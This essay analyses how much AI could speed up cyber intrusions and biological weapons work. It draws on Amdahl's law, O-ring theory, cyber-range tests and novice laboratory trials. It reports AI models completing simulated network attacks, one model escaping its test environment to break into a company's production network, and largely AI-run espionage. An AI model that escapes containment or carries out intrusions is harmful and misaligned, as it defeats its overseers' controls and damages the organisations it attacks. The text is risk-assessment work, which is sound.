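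The earlier 100-day project had 10 days of waiting and 90 days of desk work. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the same project takes 19 days under Amdahl's law. Gustafson's law assumes instead that the team still works for 100 days. It waits for 10 of them and spends the other 90 on what used to be 900 days of desk work. All this would have taken 910 days without AI, so the team does 9.1 times as much as before.

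Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute rests on misunderstandings. The arithmetic supports this. Amdahl and Gustafson disagreed about which job to measure, but their formulas give the same result for the same job. The enlarged project would have taken 910 days without AI, including 10 days (1.1%) of waiting. With 1.1% as the fixed share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 9.1.

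Which law a forecast should use depends on how useful the extra work is. Amdahl's law is the right one for a team that needs one particular result. A team with a fixed deadline might consider ten times as many designs before choosing one to test, which could make the test more likely to succeed. But doing 9.1 times as much work would not give the team 9.1 times as many results, because it would still run only one test.

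### Duration, attempts and chance of success

Latency and throughput can also improve by different amounts. Suppose a team starts the desk work for its next project while it waits on the current one. Before AI, it finishes one 100-day project every 90 days. With AI that speeds up desk work tenfold, each project takes 19 days from start to finish, but the team can finish one every 9 days if it has enough equipment for the waits to overlap. Latency improves 5.3-fold and throughput tenfold.

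Latency and throughput don't measure how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt has five steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI makes three of the steps certain to succeed, that chance rises eightfold to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but an attempt that took 30 days before still takes as long.

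The improvement cuts the average wait from 960 days to 120 for someone who repeats the whole attempt until it works, but a forecast based on the duration of one attempt would show no acceleration. If 20 groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 47% to 99.7%. The two remaining steps still limit an attempt's chance of success, rather than its speed, because no improvement in the other three can raise that chance above 25%.

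In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI treat these quantities separately. They model the risk from an attack as a combination of the number of people or groups attempting it, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 20 groups that each make two attempts a year would average 1.25 successes a year at the original odds and ten at the improved odds. How long an attempt takes affects the risk only by changing the number of attempts. Halving that time could double the number for a group that starts again as soon as it finishes, but would not change it for a group that tries once a year for unrelated reasons.

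The eightfold gain depends on two assumptions, and the more fragile one is that the steps succeed or fail independently. If half of all groups were competent and passed every step, while the rest failed every step, each step would still have a 50% success rate, but half of all attempts would succeed, not 3%. Making three steps certain would then achieve nothing, because the incompetent groups would still fail the other two. SaferAI's companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), therefore asks experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. Multiplying their answers doesn't require assuming independence, although the result is only as good as the experts' guesses.

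The calculation also assumes that a failure at any step means restarting the whole attempt. If people can instead spot a failed step at once and repeat only that step, each six-day step takes two tries on average and the chain takes 60 days. Making three steps certain cuts this to 42 days, a 1.4-fold gain instead of an eightfold one. How soon people notice a mistake and how much work it spoils can therefore matter more than how often they make one.

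### O-rings and weak links

The economist Michael Kremer named chains like this after the O-rings, the one kind of component whose malfunction in the cold caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives a production function for work in which a mistake at any of many tasks can ruin the product. Each worker has a quality *q*, which can be the chance of doing a task correctly, and expected output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together.

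Small differences in quality on each task then become large differences in the final result. In a process with 20 tasks, workers who get each task right 99% of the time complete the whole process without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 36% for workers who get each task right 95% of the time. Kremer used this to help explain the very large productivity gaps between rich and poor countries.

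In this model, two mediocre workers cannot replace one good worker within a single chain, but a firm can run as many copies of the whole process as it likes. In the five-step example, eight unaided groups would produce as many successes on average as one group with AI, but they would need eight times the materials and equipment. A shortage of equipment therefore matters more to people who often fail, and a tool that raises their success rate also lets them get more successes from each piece of equipment.

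Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. The most skilled workers then take the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more of the work already done. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By the same reasoning, AI that prevents mistakes late in a chain saves more work than AI that prevents equally common mistakes early on.

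In Gans and Goldfarb's model in *O-Ring Automation*, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends that time on the others, much as the laboratory moves its spare money to the slow tasks. If the group in the five-step example used the time it saved to practise the two unaided steps, and got each right 70% of the time instead of 50%, its overall chance would be 49% instead of 25%. A forecaster who holds the unaided steps constant may underestimate the gain. The value of automating one task therefore also depends on which others a machine already does, so estimating each step separately can mislead.

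Macroeconomists use "weak links" for the same idea in whole economies. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume a CES function with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. In the simplest version of their model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. They cite estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital that mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks is lower still. They also point out that computing has become vastly more plentiful since 2000, yet computers' share of US business income has dropped from about 4.3% to 3%. When inputs are complements, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share.

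Jones and Tonetti also find that 87% of US private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Better machines on the same tasks contributed little by themselves, which agrees with Benjamin Jones's point about breadth. The estimate is shaky because they measured which tasks were automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If historical patterns continue, their model projects growth reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

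Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes another calculation by Charles Jones. The post is by the managing editor of the journal that published a related article by Jones. In the calculation, GDP would rise by just 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, amounting to half of the economy's inputs. The CES formula gives that figure if half the inputs become unlimited and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.5 output would double, and at 0.7 it would be about five times as high. Jones offers such calculations as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity assumed.

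Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can severely disrupt the whole chain. His example is someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the earlier theory paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a problem at any point in a production chain can likewise cut output substantially if the inputs are complements. An attacker may need to break only one link in the victim's chain, but still has to complete every necessary step of the attack.

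## Cyber intrusion: what waits on networks, targets and defenders

Nearly all of a cyber intruder's work happens on computers that respond in a fraction of a second, with no cells to grow or chemical reactions to wait for, so a forecaster would expect the fixed share to be small. Most of the remaining waits are for people, either at the target or among its defenders.

### The seven stages of an attack

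Google DeepMind uses the seven-stage version of the attack chain published by Lockheed Martin, an American defence company. In *reconnaissance*, the intruder gathers information about the target. *Weaponization* means preparing the malicious software, *delivery* means getting it to the target, and *exploitation* means using it to take advantage of a weakness. *Installation* gives the intruder a lasting presence. *Command and control* lets the intruder direct the compromised machines from outside, and *actions on objectives* means carrying out the purpose of the attack, such as stealing data or shutting something down.

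Defenders find the chain useful because interrupting one stage can stop everything after it. It is a poor guide to how long an intrusion takes, because the stages differ in length and specialists divide them differently. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI attackers by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, also lists seven stages, but five of them come after the intruder gets in, compared with three of Lockheed Martin's. A forecaster who weighted every stage equally would get quite different answers from the two lists.

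### Where the effort went before AI

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public attempt to assess the stages of a cyberattack. The team started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued in over 20 countries. People had tried to use AI at every stage, mostly for research, writing and help with code. The team picked seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overwhelming a service with traffic). In each chain it looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill, and asked where AI could reduce those demands. It wants to reassess the same set of attacks each time models improve, to track how the demands change.

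To find the bottlenecks, the team drew on records of past breaches and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a typical Google specialist without AI. The team converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

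| Stage | Average share of effort and money | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |

Reconnaissance and weaponization, which are mostly research and programming, accounted for 55% of the total cost. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, the cost of these attacks would fall by a factor of about 2.2, or about 2.9 if exploitation were free as well. The costs of major data breaches are spread more evenly across the stages, so an attacker would gain less from help with preparation alone.

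The experts counted days of work, so the table doesn't show shares of elapsed time. Someone who works for two days and then waits three weeks for a reply has spent two days of work. The survey therefore mainly covers the part of an attack that AI might shorten, and leaves out the waiting that Amdahl's law is about.

The averages are also sensitive to outliers. The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 alone raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The experts also worked from a detailed account of each attack, so their estimates leave out the time the original attackers presumably spent on dead ends.

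The framework came with 50 test challenges, and the first results are now dated. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, solved 11 of the challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at tasks that involved staying undetected (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (6%). *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

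The framework's distinction between two kinds of uplift has held up better. "Capability uplift" lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" lets attackers do more of what they already do, faster. In 2025 the team saw mainly throughput uplift. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judging that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

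### Complete simulated intrusions

A short challenge tests one skill at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks, to test whether a model can carry an attack from one stage to the next.

One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Within weeks, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covered a further round of tests, in which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a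 seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10.

The institute then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in, so the models found routes that nobody had intended. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public versions keep.

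GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The NCSC nevertheless responded to the result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

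Five hours is good evidence of how fast the thinking can go, but weak evidence of how long a real intrusion would take, because a range leaves out most of what a real intruder waits for. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in July, the AI Security Institute said that its ranges started at first access to the network. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model therefore never had to wait for an employee to do something, and had no reason to slow down to avoid being noticed. In Amdahl's terms, the institute measured the part of the process that AI speeds up, with much of the fixed share removed.

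### Which stages wait, and on what

Reconnaissance, weaponization and exploitation consist largely of analysis and writing code. An attacker who already knew everything about the target and its software would finish them quickly, so most of the time they take comes from not knowing these things. Some of the time is physical waiting for programs to run and remote machines to respond. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a computer needs at least a tenth of a second to send a message to another 10,000 kilometres away and get a reply. Ten thousand such exchanges, one after another, would take about 17 minutes. That delay could be significant if a program finishes everything else in five hours, but hardly if a team takes months.

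Delivery sometimes has to wait for somebody at the target to read a message or answer a call. This delay is human rather than physical. The person might respond within a minute or be on holiday for a fortnight, and a more skilled intruder can do little to shorten the wait. Not every attack depends on such a response. Of the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, 11% began with a deceptive phone call and 6% with a deceptive email, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Another 32% began with a software flaw, which an intruder can usually exploit without any action by people at the target.

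Installation and command and control are mostly quick technical work, but the intruder may still lack access to the systems that matter. If only a few people use those systems, and rarely, the intruder may wait weeks for a chance to gain access. This wait again depends on how the target's people work, and it varies so much between organisations that an average would not be very informative.

Copying data in the last stage is the clearest physical bottleneck. The minimum time is the amount of data divided by the capacity of the slowest link along the route. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so backing one up takes at least 22 hours on a connection of 100 megabits per second, or 2.2 hours on one ten times as fast.

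How much this limits an attack depends on its purpose. Ten gigabytes take only 13 minutes to transfer on the slower of those two connections, and an attack meant to shut a system down may move almost no data. Denial of service is limited by how much traffic the attacker can generate, which Rodriguez and colleagues list as one of its bottlenecks. An attack on an industrial plant may also have to wait for the machinery to respond.

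Intruders may move slowly to avoid being detected by defenders, and faster software alone will not remove this delay. Defenders can also end the attempt, so the intruder faces a deadline as well, which Amdahl's law does not account for.

### How fast real intrusions move

Security companies publish measurements of how long parts of an intrusion take. The data come from each company's own customers and investigations, and the companies sell protection against the attacks they describe.

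| Interval | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to spread inside the network, criminal groups (average) | 29 minutes in 2025 | 98 minutes in 2021 | CrowdStrike |
| First access to hand-off to a second group (median) | 22 seconds in 2025 | More than 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
| Time before anyone at the target knows (median) | 14 days in 2025 | 11 days in 2024 | Kutscher |
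| Release of a fix to first use of the flaw (mean) | An estimated −7 days | Not given | Kutscher |

The first row shows what the industry calls breakout time. CrowdStrike's annual *Global Threat Report* (2026) put the fastest case at 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of first access, but that figure doesn't include the time needed to finish the transfer. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives average breakout times of 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024.

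Breakout has become about 3.4 times faster in four years, but this barely shortens the whole operation. If preparation takes weeks, cutting breakout from 98 minutes to 29 saves just over an hour. The change matters much more to defenders, who have only those minutes to contain the intrusion before it spreads beyond one machine.

A simple model shows how much spreading faster helps an intruder. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders need an hour on average to shut an intruder out, and that they are equally likely to succeed in any given minute. The chance that an intruder who needs *t* minutes to spread gets there first is then e^(−*t*/60). Cutting the time from 98 minutes to 29 triples that chance, from 20% to 62%, although it hardly shortens the operation as a whole. If the defenders then halve their own average to 30 minutes, the chance falls back to 38%. Being a little faster than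 the other side helps a lot, but further speed helps less and less. If the defenders still averaged an hour, even spreading instantly would only raise the intruder's chance from 62% to 100%.

It is unclear how much of the acceleration AI has caused. CrowdStrike credits AI and reports 89% more activity by attackers who use it. But breakout time had already halved between 2021 and 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures.

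The hand-off figure shows that forecasters can't assume a human delay is fixed. Some criminal groups specialise in getting in and then pass the access to others, who do the damage. The hand-off used to take more than eight hours, partly because the first group sold its access on underground markets. It now takes 22 seconds, a drop that Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes to groups working together directly and preparing the hand-off in advance. That explanation doesn't depend on AI. In 2022 a forecaster might reasonably have put those eight hours in the fixed share, since better thinking doesn't make a buyer appear sooner.

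For spies, dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) is closer to a measure of success than of an attack's length, because spies want to stay. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025, as did cases of North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. Mandiant thinks the number of such cases probably explains why the overall median rose. Extortionists, by contrast, have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases the target first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. If AI lets criminals finish sooner and spies hide longer, the overall median could rise or fall.

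The last row of the table has a negative number because attackers, on average, used a flaw a week before its fix came out. Defenders get no head start on flaws that are attacked before a fix exists. When a flaw becomes public before it is attacked, attacks follow soon after. In its August *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) found that when someone had published a working demonstration of a flaw, 88% of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the demonstration.

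The sample includes only flaws that were attacked, so the figure does not mean that attackers use 88% of all such flaws within two days. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard and now includes automated attacks. That change could make attackers look faster than in earlier editions even if none had sped up.

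### Largely automated intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen Hamilton describes as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. The consultancy says AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. The firm works in AI for attack and defence and wants the United States to invest in both faster, but Anthropic was the one that found the campaign.

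"Almost entirely" refers to a share of the work, which can differ from the share of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does 95% of the work in an operation and a person makes five decisions. If each decision takes ten minutes, the decisions add less than an hour. If the person looks in only once a day, the operation could be held up for most of a week, and waiting for decisions would take up nearly all the elapsed time. But an attacker who trusted the AI more could choose to drop those waits, so they hardly belong in a permanent fixed share of the time.

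Later cases involved even less human direction. In July 2026 an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Unlike the simulated ranges, these targets had real staff and defences.

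eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral overstated the risk. Twelve hours is longer than the fastest run on Zero Energy but of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that a real company's network doesn't always add days of waiting. But this is a single success, and people seldom publicise attempts that stall.

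### The defenders' slow step

Defence also takes several steps. Someone has to find a flaw, someone has to write and test a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its effort to use AI to find flaws in important software and get them fixed, moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to patching them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that finding a flaw takes 30 days, writing the fix takes 10 and installing it takes 20. If AI makes the finding ten times faster and the writing five times faster, the total drops from 60 days to 25, and installation takes up 20 of those. Even if finding and writing took no time at all, the whole process would be only three times faster. The same arithmetic limits an attacker's gains, but for the defender the share of time that AI doesn't shorten looks large.

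British officials describe a similar shift. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. If so, both finding flaws and writing fixes have sped up, and the slow step is now customers installing the fixes.

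Those customers have limited capacity as well as slow procedures. An organisation that can test and install 100 fixes a month but receives 150 falls behind by 50 every month. After half a year, 300 fixes are waiting, and each new one waits three months. A wave of discoveries can therefore leave some flaws open for longer at some organisations, even though the fixes are written sooner. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for a wave of fixes, which the NCSC expects to address decades of neglected weaknesses. By 1 December the NCSC's advice had become more urgent, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised it as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

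Patching within hours would be a big change for an organisation used to waiting for a maintenance window, yet hardly any of the delay is physical. Installing a fix on one machine usually takes minutes. The rest of the time is spent checking that the fix doesn't break anything, agreeing on when to interrupt the service, and finding every machine that needs it. AI could help with the checking and the finding. But defenders have good reason to let AI act on its own less often than attackers do, because a defender who crashes a system by mistake causes the outage the organisation was trying to avoid, while an attacker loses only one attempt. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace, Martin reported.

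AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other part of the defenders' work. If attackers use a flaw a week before a fix exists, installing fixes faster can't help the first victims, but finding the flaw earlier might. Defenders may also be getting better at detecting intrusions. Organisations were the first to notice an intrusion into their own systems in 52% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43% the year before.

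The increase in attacks that many officials expect had also not appeared by early November. Martin reported that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, but at the 2025 median of 122 days undetected, half of the spying operations that began in early July would still have been hidden when Horne spoke. Criminal attacks come to light much sooner, so the lack of an increase in them is more informative.

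### Is the fixed share really the smallest?

Physical waits very likely make up a smaller share of cyber intrusion than of any other dangerous activity, with the possible exception of AI research. These waits are the travel time of signals, the running time of programs and the transfer of data. They usually add up to minutes or hours, in operations that used to take people weeks or months. The share may be larger in AI research, where experiments that occupy large numbers of chips can run for much longer than a file transfer.

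But the fixed share also includes time spent waiting for people, and nobody seems to have measured that share for a whole intrusion. Google DeepMind's survey measured effort but not waiting time, and the simulated ranges left out most of the people. Each industry figure covers only one interval, and only in intrusions that got far enough to be recorded.

How much AI can speed up an intrusion probably varies too much between kinds of intrusion for a single ranking to capture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group will accept almost any victim and spends ten days on work and half a day waiting. Waiting takes up about 5% of the total, so AI that did the work 20 times faster would make the operation 10.5 times as fast. A spy who needs one particular ministry's files might spend 50 days on work and another 50 waiting for access. The same AI would make the spy's operation only about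 1.9 times as fast, and no AI could more than double its speed unless the waiting got shorter.

The claim therefore looks right for the criminal group, and a speedup of ten times or more is plausible. It may well be wrong for the spy, but spies seldom need more speed. They would benefit seriously from AI that improved their chance of getting in, or let one team watch 20 ministries at once, even if each operation still took months.

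## Biological weapons development: what waits on the laboratory

Biological weapons work involves physical waits that a cyber intrusion mostly lacks. Cells grow at their own pace, and somebody has to handle them in a wet lab. But history and the few experiments on AI assistance suggest that much of the time is spent getting procedures to work at all, rather than waiting for cells to grow. The share of time that AI cannot shorten therefore depends heavily on whether it can supply practical skill, and researchers disagree about that.

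### The broad stages

Public risk assessments describe the work in broad stages, which can be summarized as planning, acquisition, production, preparation and release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), lists more stages, from gathering information to possible release, but they cover the same work.

| Stage | What is mainly information | What needs people, equipment or biological time |
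|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Acquisition | Knowing what the work requires | Obtaining it from other people and organisations |
| Production | Instructions, and working out why something failed | Laboratory skill, equipment and growth |
| Preparation | Interpreting test results | Handling and testing physical material |
| Release | Planning the act | The act itself |

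Every stage after planning mixes physical work with work that AI could speed up. Even during production, a person who spends a month in the laboratory may spend most of it trying to work out why an experiment failed. The review doesn't give durations for the stages, so nobody can use them to calculate a ceiling on how much AI could speed up the whole process. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI provides uplift, but mainly on digital tasks, and that practical skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers.

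### What past programmes took

The best evidence on how long the work takes comes from programmes that ended long before modern AI. The figures below come from official accounts and historians' estimates, and those for the secret programmes are rough.

| Programme | Years | People | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1943–1969 | About 3,900 at the wartime peak | About $700 million in total, not adjusted for inflation | Built a stockpile, never used it, and destroyed it after President Nixon ended the programme |
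| Soviet Union | 1928 to about 1992 | Tens of thousands in the 1980s, with some estimates near 60,000 | No reliable total | Produced weapons on a large scale; an accidental release in 1979 killed more than 60 people |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect | About 1990–1995 | A small team in a sect with roughly 10,000 members in Japan | The sect's wealth ran to hundreds of millions of dollars | Several attempted biological attacks, with no known deaths |

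A weapons programme may continue after producing its first weapon, so its total length can overstate how long that weapon took. Iraq revived its programme in 1985 and had filled munitions by the end of 1990, though it never used them. Five years is still far longer than any single culture takes to grow, and building facilities, recruiting staff and repeating failed work must account for much of the difference.

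Aum Shinrikyo is the case people cite most often as reassurance. The sect had money, scientifically trained members and several years of little police interference, but its biological attacks failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues, Center for a New American Security, 2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned former members, compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty but some are loaded. One group's failure is weak evidence about the next, particularly if the next has better advice.

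The programmes are also a small and unusual sample. The states wanted arsenals that an army could store and rely on, a much harder goal than a single attack. Historians can study only the programmes that came to light.

### Tacit knowledge as the main barrier

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, concludes from these cases that the greatest barrier to making biological weapons was specialised knowledge. Many officials had assumed that a state or group with enough money and materials could make them easily. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, studied the archives, and found that the work was slow and expensive and rarely achieved what its sponsors wanted.

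The argument is that living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so written instructions leave out a lot of what a worker needs to know. Experienced people know the rest, and teams who have worked together for years hold much of it collectively. A programme's success therefore depends on how well it lets people build up knowledge and pass it on. Secrecy makes this harder, because managers who fear discovery split up teams and limit who may talk to whom. Kathleen Vogel makes a related case in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), which criticises intelligence analysts for concentrating on materials and equipment and neglecting the social side of laboratory work.

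If this is right, most of the delay in past programmes came from repeated failure. Whether AI can shorten that delay depends on whether it can replace an experienced colleague.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, objects to treating tacit knowledge as one barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) note that earlier researchers distinguished three types. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, like muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge is spread across a group. Jia and colleagues add that these skills differ greatly in how long they take to learn, so lumping them together makes the barrier look harder to overcome than it is. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

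The degree figure shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students learn it from teachers, over years, in institutions set up to help them succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument largely concerns people who lack those conditions. Settling the dispute takes an experiment, since no past programme had a machine that would answer questions at any hour.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran the largest published experiment of this kind (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025, they came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions.

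The participants attempted five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

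Before the trial began, the researchers had registered one main outcome, completing the three tasks at the core of the workflow.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | P = 0.759 |
| Succeeded at the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
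| Success at a typical task, from a statistical model of all five | | | 1.42 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

So AI did not measurably help novices finish. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four (P = 0.759). The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference in cell culture was significant only among people who kept attending, and that comparison is less trustworthy because excluding people who left can undo the balance that random assignment created.

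Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model after seeing the data, to get more information from a trial that few people finished. It combines the evidence from all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. The central estimate is a modest benefit, with an interval from a moderate handicap to just over a two-and-a-half-fold gain. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. For the whole core workflow, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the typical gain across the tasks, as in the earlier chain of independent steps, would overstate the total because people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others.

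AI had a clearer effect on how far people got through the tasks. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group. They estimated the probability that AI gave a real advantage at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore reports a positive trend, but no significant advantage on its most demanding measure.

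### What the trial found about speed

Hong and colleagues mostly reported success rates, but they also measured time. On average, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The calculation counts anyone who never succeeded as still working when the study ended, so part of the six-day difference reflects more people in the AI group succeeding rather than people working faster. The other tasks showed no significant difference in time. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so the time spent on any one is hard to interpret.

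Any time AI saved must have come from fewer failed attempts, since the cells grew no faster. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, illustrates this. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience tried a routine, harmless procedure that takes about three days. The first two days generally ended with an overnight wait. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without.

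Ten people are far too few to estimate those rates reliably. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. If the rates are accurate and the odds stay the same on each try, a first success would take an average of 5 days with AI and 15 days without.

Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a test of method and don't claim a significant result. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure how often people succeed alone. The paper's count of second attempts is inconsistent. One more person in the internet group succeeded, which should bring the total to two, but the paper gives three. Participants complained that the model's long answers slowed them down. In an earlier version of the setup, with video and audio, people got instructions to press a red button on machines that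 had none.

### The same novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with the models.

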